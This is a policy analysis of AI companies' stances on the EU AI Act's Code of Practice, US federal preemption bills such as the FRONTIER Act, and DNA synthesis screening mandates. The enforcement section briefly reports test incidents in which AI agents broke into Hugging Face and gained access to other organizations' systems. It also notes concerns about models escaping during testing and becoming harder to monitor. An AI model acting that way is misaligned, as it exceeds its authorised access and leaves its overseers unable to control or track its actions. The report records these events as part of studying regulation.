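In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta fit the supposed pattern of AI companies welcoming biosecurity rules and fighting broad AI laws. Anthropic never fit it well, since it bargained over SB 1047 and supported the next two bills. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's position on state laws no longer fit either, because the company had endorsed an Illinois law that regulates its own conduct rather than a supplier's.

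Companies have grown more accepting of state laws partly because the laws have become less strict. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and would have tied their liability to the quality of their safety plans. SB 53 does neither. The audit in Illinois is the main exception to this trend. If SB 1047 came up again unchanged, OpenAI might well oppose it again, and Anthropic might again ask for amendments.

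Google and Meta both opposed a demanding bill in 2024, and neither registered a position on the less demanding one that followed, so it is unclear whether either company's position has changed.

Trade associations changed their positions least. TechNet wanted further amendments to SB 53 even after legislators had removed the audits and cut the fines, and it opposed SB 315 while two leading developers supported it. A developer can avoid choosing a side by endorsing a bill in public while paying dues to an association that lobbies against it. It can then expect some credit if the bill passes and some relief if the bill fails.

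## Company positions on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

AI companies took positions on American state bills while those bills could still fail, but their best-documented choice in the European Union, whether to sign a voluntary Code of Practice, came after the law had passed. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other businesses build into their products. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published the Code, which was written by independent experts and sets out one way to comply. Companies that didn't sign had to find their own way to satisfy the Act.

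### Duties on all models and extra duties on the most advanced

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These requirements do not concern biological weapons.

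The duties that do concern them apply only to models with "systemic risk," the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists what their developers must do in addition:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests, which are organized attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it;
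- assess and reduce the risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

An open license does not exempt a model's developer from these duties. That matters to Meta, which had objected to SB 1047 partly because of the bill's effect on open models. Companies got extra time for models that were already on the market when the duties began, so a developer's obligations can differ between its models.

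### Biological risk in the Code of Practice

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. Companies that follow it must assess four dangers: CBRN weapons, cyber offence (help with hacking), loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* lists lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons as an example of a systemic risk. The EU therefore regulates biological risk within a broad AI law and places the duty on the developer.

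The developer first writes a safety and security framework explaining how it will identify these risks and keep them at an acceptable level, and then has to put it into practice. *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits companies to testing models throughout their lives and continually checking that their safeguards work. Those safeguards must often be at least "state of the art," unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This standard is more demanding than California's SB 53, which lets developers decide what their safety plans contain. However, the leading developers know the state of the art better than any regulator and can influence what counts as meeting the standard.

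Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, says the Act also requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Illinois audits instead check whether companies comply with their own frameworks.

### Who signed the Code

As of September 2026, the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not listed. The EU's AI Act still binds companies that did not sign. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they must demonstrate compliance by other means.

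The signatures on the Code overlap only partly with those on the June 2026 letter about DNA screening.

| Company | EU Code of Practice | June 2026 letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Signed | Chief executive and others signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Chief executive signed |
| Google | Signed | Chief executive of Google DeepMind and another executive signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Chief executive of Microsoft AI and another executive signed |
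| Amazon | Signed | Nobody on the June 4 list |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Nobody on the June 4 list |
| Meta | Refused | Chief AI officer signed |

Meta comes closest to the pattern that the diversion view predicts. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, signed a request for Congress to regulate DNA suppliers, while the company refused a code for AI developers. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta claimed the Code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." Neither complaint is specifically about biological risk, and Wang's signature does not establish Meta's position on screening. But Meta could have accepted the safety chapter and declined the other two, as xAI did, so a dislike of the copyright or paperwork rules does not fully explain its refusal.

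In July 2026, Meta signed a separate European code on labeling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organizations had joined by the end of that month. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented this as a continuation of labeling work Meta had announced in February 2024. Meta seems more willing to sign codes that match something it already does.

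xAI's record is the reverse of Meta's, since it is absent from the letter but committed itself to the one chapter of the Code that covers biological weapons.

Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025 with reservations, saying it was concerned about the effect of the EU's AI rules on innovation. It had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. When Google later joined the labeling code, Massin (2026) wrote in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that the company was building on its 2025 signature.

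### Lobbying before the Code, and delay after it

Well before signing the Code, OpenAI lobbied for a narrow reading of "high-risk," the Act's term for AI in sensitive settings such as hiring. The Act places a long list of duties on high-risk AI, and a narrow reading would have made those duties apply less often to companies like OpenAI. The final Act instead gave general-purpose models separate rules, which OpenAI agreed to follow by signing the Code. A company can consistently oppose being in one legal category and accept another, but OpenAI's positions also fit a company that first tried to reduce its obligations and then accepted the rest.

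One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had feared that lawmakers would exempt developers of general-purpose models. The final Act did not exempt them.

In 2026, a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. This helps AI companies that sell such systems or supply the models inside them. The amendments did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, so developers' duties on biological risk stayed on schedule.

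The US government has also put pressure on the European Commission. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026, President Trump said the EU was "robbing" American companies. AI companies may benefit if such complaints make the Commission cautious, but the complaints are not evidence of what any AI company asked for.

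### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers for breaking the rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). *EU-Kommission* also reports that the Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

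The Commission has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the Commission's AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

The European Commission's AI Office used its new powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models, dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but the press had already reported the requests by August 26.

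The Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The other, about safety, went to some of the most advanced developers. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were among them.

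All the companies had answered the Commission by November 9. Answering is only weak evidence of goodwill, because the Commission can follow an ignored request with one backed by fines.

OpenAI and Anthropic drew further attention over incidents in tests that summer. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's models had gained access to other organizations' systems. The companies reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She did not accuse the companies of hiding anything, and said they sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

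On November 6 the Commission sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, where Europe had been affected and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen said a formal investigation could follow. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them, which could complicate an investigation.

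Most of this activity has been about cybersecurity and control, and it shows little about how companies carry out their duties on biological risks. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said the present risks were mainly in cybersecurity and described AI-assisted biological weapons as a more serious risk for the future. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants strict enforcement, had warned in July against neglecting biological risks just because there had been no visible "warning shot." Civil-society groups have since told EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check those claims.

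### What a signature shows

A company might sign the Code because it agrees with the rules, because signing is the cheapest way to comply with a law it must follow anyway, or because it fears that refusing would attract regulators' attention.

Saving money gave every signatory a reason to sign, whatever it thought of the rules. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. It also accepted that they might need time to introduce some measures, such as those on cybersecurity. Google's decision fits this explanation well, because the company signed while publicly criticizing the rules.

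Fear of scrutiny is harder to assess. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Virkkunen gave this some support in August when she said the Commission had not sent its safety questions to every developer because it had already worked closely with some of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic received the most pointed questions of the year even though both had signed. Meta, which refused to sign, would be a better test. If the Commission questioned Meta more heavily than signatories with similar models and no comparable incidents, that would suggest that refusing to sign led to more scrutiny. The Commission has not published a full list of the companies it questioned, so outsiders cannot yet make that comparison.

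Companies' voluntary choices are better evidence of agreement. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California before it passed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois audit law. Those choices make it more believable that the two companies accept some duties on developers, including duties on biological risk. Google has no comparable endorsement on record. xAI signed only part of the Code, even though signing all of it would have brought more legal certainty, so it evidently distinguished between the chapters and found the safety rules easier to accept.

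The signatories' conduct after signing may be more revealing than their signatures. They belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code, and a company that agrees with the biological duties should not use those meetings to argue for weaker tests. In answering the Commission's November questions, OpenAI and Anthropic have to explain how they changed their risk assessments and security after the summer's incidents. Changes they made before the Commission asked would be better evidence of commitment than later ones.

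## Company positions on federal preemption and a national AI law

The EU's AI Act gives developers one set of rules across all member states. The United States has no federal equivalent, and some AI companies and trade groups want Congress to override the state laws passed in the meantime. A company that wants state laws removed before any federal duties exist is acting as the diversion view predicts, but one that wants a strong federal law to replace them may simply prefer a single set of rules to fifty different ones.

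### OpenAI's request in March 2025

In March 2025, while the Trump administration was collecting ideas for an AI action plan, OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily let a federal office review their models. In return, the government could give them legal protections, including an exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models (Insurance Journal, 2025). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff."

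OpenAI offered little in exchange for federal preemption. Its proposed framework would give companies a single "front door" to the federal government's experts, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that it would not set rules. No state had a broad frontier AI law yet, so OpenAI was mainly asking for protection from laws that states might still pass.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that state laws risked "bogging down innovation." Fortune cited a count of 741 pending state AI bills. That count is a poor measure of the burden from frontier safety laws because it included AI bills of every kind, including overlapping ones on discrimination in Texas and California.

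OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress," according to the National Law Review. Nine months later, the president tried to act without Congress, an approach at odds with OpenAI's statement.

By August 2025, OpenAI was making a much milder request than asking Congress to cancel state rules. In a letter to California, where legislators were still working on SB 53, OpenAI (2025) recommended avoiding "duplication and inconsistencies" between the state's rules and those of similar democratic governments. It mentioned that it had just announced its intention to sign the EU's Code of Practice and had committed to federal evaluations of its models.

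### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The moratorium would not have created any federal safety duties for AI developers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in a New York Times opinion article in June 2025. He thought it was far too blunt for such a fast-changing technology, and proposed that Congress require developers to be open about their safety testing. He was willing to let this federal standard replace state laws once it existed, but objected to removing those laws first.

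OpenAI's March request had been narrower than the moratorium, because it covered only rules on frontier model security and offered federal review in return. But both would have freed developers from state requirements without imposing binding federal ones.

The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hardly any senator was willing to defend a ban on state laws without a federal law to replace them, but the vote is weaker evidence of how senators would vote on a bill that combined preemption with serious federal duties.

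### Preemption by executive action

President Trump then tried something similar on his own authority with Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion federal program for expanding broadband.

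An executive order cannot repeal a state law, a point OpenAI had made in a footnote about preemption in general. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made the same argument against the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the technology industry welcomed the order, but this does not establish any individual developer's position.

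xAI attacked a state law directly. It sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as did the Justice Department, and Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The original law mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, so the lawsuit reveals little about xAI's view of frontier safety laws.

The administration could also stop state bills by pressuring legislators. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

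In a framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said the framework "underscores the urgency" of American leadership in AI and warned that overly restrictive rules might face legal challenges. Four months earlier, CCIA's chief economist had estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that was extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

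### OpenAI's blueprint and the Great American AI Act

OpenAI published a much more demanding proposal on June 2, 2026, the day before the open letter on DNA screening. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company asked Congress to build on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have to

- test for severe risks, including biological ones, and put safeguards in place;
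- publish their safety frameworks;
- hire independent auditors every year;
- report serious incidents, secure their models against theft and protect whistleblowers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would also have to evaluate the most capable models before their release, once it had enough staff and expertise. But it could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release its model without penalty.

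OpenAI still wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks, but "with this comprehensive federal framework in place." In return for preemption, it now offered binding duties instead of the voluntary cooperation it had offered in March 2025. The safety blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that such a deal could be acceptable in principle "if details are good."

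Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft Great American AI Act on June 4. It would have made companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety plans for frontier models and hire licensed auditors to check compliance every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. The main duties on developers would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

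*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two trade groups among the supporters, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. The labor federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups attacked the preemption clause. So did 203 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, in a letter to Congress reported in Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

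They had reason to worry about how broad the clause was. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the clause would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI content. Neither law is mainly about catastrophic harm. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI accepted the draft's federal duties and considered it the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

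OpenAI viewed the draft favorably but did not quite endorse it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called the draft "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills. They introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The larger the developer, the more requirements it must meet, in addition to those for smaller developers.

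| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from models used internally |
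| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Have a licensed outside organization continually judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk as SB 53. The first kind of incident it lists is a model helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The help must be "not publicly available," and the bill excludes information that can be found elsewhere in much the same form. The definition therefore includes the idea of marginal risk, but the bill still places duties on the developer.

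The transparency rules go beyond SB 53, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if someone's life was in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

Independent verification would be the bill's largest addition to state law. A verification organization, unlike an Illinois auditor, would judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough. The bill defines that as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization would have access to internal records and staff, report at least every six months, and have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Secretary if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would protect licensed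 verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe but would not give developers similar protection.

The Commerce Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger continued. Violations could cost $10 million per day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison. The bill would also benefit developers by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

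Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, credited the bill for its emergency power but thought it left too much to developers. Developers would still make the first decision on whether to release a dangerous model, and they would weigh its benefits against its risks while having a strong commercial incentive to release it.

### Section 9(b) and the laws it would override

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI. California's AB 1864 would survive, because its duties fall on companies that make DNA.

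The bill doesn't define "new", and the word could mislead readers because the section applies to enforcing laws as well as adopting them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) removes most of the doubt by naming SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. Congress would therefore be replacing Illinois's outside audit requirement, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed.

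Replacing the three state laws with the bill might be an improvement. None of them has an outside party judge whether safeguards are adequate, and none grants emergency powers like those in the bill. Someone who cared only about preventing a biological attack could reasonably give up the state laws to get both.

The bill's timing is harder to defend. Preemption would presumably take effect at once, because Section 9 has no delayed start date, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Verification would start even later, because the Commerce Department would first have to license the organizations that do it. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. The preemption is narrower than in the June draft,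 but ARI noted that it has no expiry date.

*What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collected praise for the revised bill from nine organizations. Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful as written, now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." The Foundation for American Innovation, a co-organizer of the letter on DNA screening, praised its focus on "the handful of companies pushing the frontier." None of the nine was an AI developer or a technology trade group, but this doesn't show that developers opposed the bill, since Trahan's office chose whom to quote.

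### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules and the November elections

OpenAI's position shifted further after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it asked California to add requirements to SB 53, a law it now publicly supported, and described this as an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry," Fortune (2026) reported.

On September 9, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national regulation based on what AI models can do. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quotes his view that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments." According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI asked for common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates,"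 which would apply to both OpenAI and its competitors. "Gates" may mean that a model would have to pass an evaluation before release, which would be stricter than the June blueprint, or only that it would have to undergo one.

Lehane added that OpenAI would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. The same day, the company backed four California bills, described in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Two of them, on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, appear to be SB 813 and AB 1405. A third concerned children's use of companion chatbots. The newspaper said the fourth would make AI models follow federal screening standards against biological threats, but this appears to misdescribe AB 1864, which applies such standards to DNA suppliers.

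Congress did not meet OpenAI's timetable. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December, but the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption," meaning it would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. She has not released the full text.

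The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose how much they use AI to develop new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will have to be reintroduced. At a panel on December 1, Butler and Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be. He also described CCIA's aims more moderately than its lobbying might suggest, saying "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective." In May, CCIA had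 asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of fragmented regulation, but he signed it.

| Company or group | Position on overriding state AI laws |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | March 2025: wanted preemption in return for voluntary federal review. June 2026: wanted it once a binding federal framework was in place |
| Anthropic | June 2025: Amodei opposed the moratorium but would let a federal transparency standard replace state laws |
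| xAI | Sued over Colorado's AI Act; position on frontier safety laws unclear |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta | Unclear |
| *CCIA* | Wants one national standard; estimated large savings from preemption in November 2025 |
| *Business Software Alliance; Information Technology Industry Council* | June 2026: supported the Great American AI Act draft |

Trade groups represent many companies at once, so their rows cannot fill in the missing positions of Google, Microsoft and Meta.

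### Whether a national risk needs a single national rule

OpenAI argues that risks to the whole country need a national rule, written by people with access to classified information and technical experts. In his July post, Lehane wrote that states "should not be asked to manage significant national security risks." OpenAI's June blueprint includes biological threats among those risks. Yet Sam Altman and Jason Kwon had just signed the letter inviting states to consider their own DNA screening requirements.

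Taken literally, the principle would rule out state laws on DNA synthesis screening, because a virus made from DNA sold in California could spread anywhere. Suppliers also ship across state lines, so differing state rules would burden them just as they burden AI developers.

The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that the signatories asked states to follow "existing federal and industry guidelines," which doesn't require states to make their own national security judgments. Under AB 1864, the federal framework determines what suppliers must screen for, and California only makes compliance compulsory. Someone could therefore consistently support AB 1864 and oppose SB 1047, which would have imposed duties written by the state.

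The reply is less useful against SB 53, because California officials don't need classified information to receive developers' reports and punish those that break their promises. Lehane seems to agree, because he praised the California, New York and Illinois laws for moving the country toward a common standard. He uses the term "reverse federalism" for states passing laws that mirror one another until Congress adopts the shared rules. OpenAI now takes much the same position on AI as the signatories took on DNA, which is that states may act if they keep their rules aligned, but Congress should set the national standard.

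OpenAI's earlier position is much harder to reconcile with the letter. In March 2025, it proposed roughly that AI companies accept voluntary review by federal experts in return for protection from state AI laws. If DNA suppliers had offered a similar deal on screening, the letter's signatories could hardly have accepted it, since they wanted a mandate to close the gaps that voluntary screening leaves.

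State laws that follow a federal template may still not match, because the federal government can replace the template, as it has already done with the one in AB 1864. If any mismatch justified blocking state laws, it would also count against the approach the letter recommends. An executive could reply that some inconsistency is tolerable while Congress delays, but that would also excuse the differences between SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

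OpenAI wants a federal AI law to override state laws on the same risks. The letter's signatories asked for a consistent national standard for DNA screening but did not explicitly ask Congress to bar stricter state rules. OpenAI might want Congress to bar stricter state rules in both areas, which would make its position consistent. If it wanted this only for AI, the obvious explanation would be that AI companies would bear the cost of stricter AI laws, while DNA suppliers would bear the cost of stricter screening laws.

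This criticism applies mainly to OpenAI. Amodei also signed the letter, but he opposed the moratorium, and Anthropic has supported state laws on both DNA screening and frontier AI. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed too, but their companies' views on preemption are too unclear for anyone to call the companies inconsistent.

OpenAI's response to Trahan's revised bill could show whether it cares more about binding federal duties or relief from state laws. The company has asked for both, and until November the leading House proposals combined them. The revised bill would set a federal floor, which would impose federal duties but leave stricter state laws in force. If OpenAI supported it, that would be good evidence that the company wants a strong federal law for its own sake. Opposition would be harder to interpret, because a company can sincerely want both strong rules and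 a single set of them. But if OpenAI opposed a floor and then accepted a law with weaker duties that overrode stricter state laws, relief from state laws would appear to be its main goal.

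## Who pays, and whether companies accept biological rules that bind them

OpenAI's position on preemption raises the suspicion that a company might want strict rules for DNA suppliers and lenient ones for itself. Screening adds a modest amount to a DNA supplier's costs and almost nothing to an AI developer's, so a developer's attitude to biological rules that apply to its own models is much better evidence of its motives than its support for screening.

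### What screening costs a DNA supplier

*AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a summary of a preprint by Acelas and colleagues, reports that checking a customer costs roughly ten times as much as checking a sequence. In the preprint, Acelas and colleagues estimate that AI help cuts the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18. They assume that screeners cost $54 an hour, so $14.04 pays for about 16 minutes of work. They used only 41 customer profiles and simulated orders, and a busy supplier might not save as much.

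Suppliers need to investigate only a small share of orders. For RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), compliance specialists at screening companies predicted that suppliers would flag 0.5 to 4 percent of orders under new rules and release at least 95 percent of those after review. RAND assumed that each flagged order would cost €100 to investigate. Averaged over all orders, that is €0.50 to €4 per order, excluding the cost of the sequence check. RAND considers €100 cautious because some companies reported costs of about $20.

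Researchers would bear some of the cost too. RAND expects that a screening mandate would reduce DNA orders in the EU by 0.6 percent, as some projects shrink, stop or move abroad. It estimates the loss at about €1,000 for each order rejected or never placed, but doesn't predict how much of their costs suppliers would pass on to customers. RAND still estimates that mandatory screening would produce €6 in benefits for every €1 spent. It adapted the model behind the British estimate of £3.50 per £1, so the two estimates are not independent.

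Some of the present cost comes from not having a clear rule. For *Competitive Compliance* (2026), Hovde, Weathers and Franz interviewed DNA suppliers and the scientists who buy from them. Nearly all said the biggest cost was uncertainty about what counts as good enough screening. Suppliers don't know whether they are spending more than their competitors, and scientists don't know which orders a supplier will question or what paperwork will satisfy it. A mandate with clear standards could therefore save money for suppliers that already screen. Two of the three authors work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for a mandate.

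### Why large suppliers want a mandate

Each DNA supplier pays for its own screening, but everyone benefits if screening prevents an attack. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wrote that some American suppliers and many foreign ones skip screening to cut costs, which gives them a market advantage. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, testers found several US companies willing to ship fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking about the buyer.

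Falling prices make this competition harder for suppliers that screen. Synthesizing the poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002. The Institute for Progress estimates that the materials cost less than $1,000 today.

About four companies control much of the bulk market for synthetic DNA: IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher. Hovde and colleagues think all four could easily afford to comply with a mandate. They also expect a US mandate to help American suppliers compete with cheaper Chinese ones, which would have to meet the same standards to sell to American customers. By January 2026, only one Chinese supplier had declared that it followed the US framework. Large suppliers also have reputations to protect. Industry representatives fear that even a near miss, such as an attack almost carried out with mail-order DNA, could turn the public against the industry.

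One concern is that large suppliers want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Hovde and colleagues reply that screening is too cheap for that. Small suppliers mostly make long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a minor expense, and many work closely with their customers and so already know them well. But if screening is that cheap, suppliers that skip it can't gain much of an advantage, unless the cost matters in the bulk market, where customers compare prices, even though it hardly matters in the specialized one. Mehta and Hopkins are more worried about capture.

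Large suppliers therefore have a commercial interest in a mandate, because it would make their competitors do the screening that large suppliers already do. AI developers that support mandatory screening would not have to do any of it themselves.

### What the same laws cost an AI developer

According to ChinaTalk, one advantage of screening is that DNA suppliers would carry most of the burden and AI developers little. A developer that runs biology experiments or owns a drug-discovery business might pay slightly more for DNA. It might also earn a little by selling AI tools for checking customers. In the experiment by Acelas and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best, passing 90 percent of the checks, while human screeners passed about 80 percent. But gathering the information cost an average of only 23 cents per customer, so the market would be tiny for a company of Google's size.

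Penalties show the difference in burden more clearly. The table gives the largest fine that an AI developer with $40 billion in annual revenue and no DNA sales could face for one violation. SB 1047's fines depended on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which the table assumes was $1 billion.

| Law or bill | Largest fine for the developer | Share of annual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
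| Cotton-Klobuchar screening bill | None | 0% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.0075% |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation causing serious harm or imminent danger | $100 million | 0.25% |
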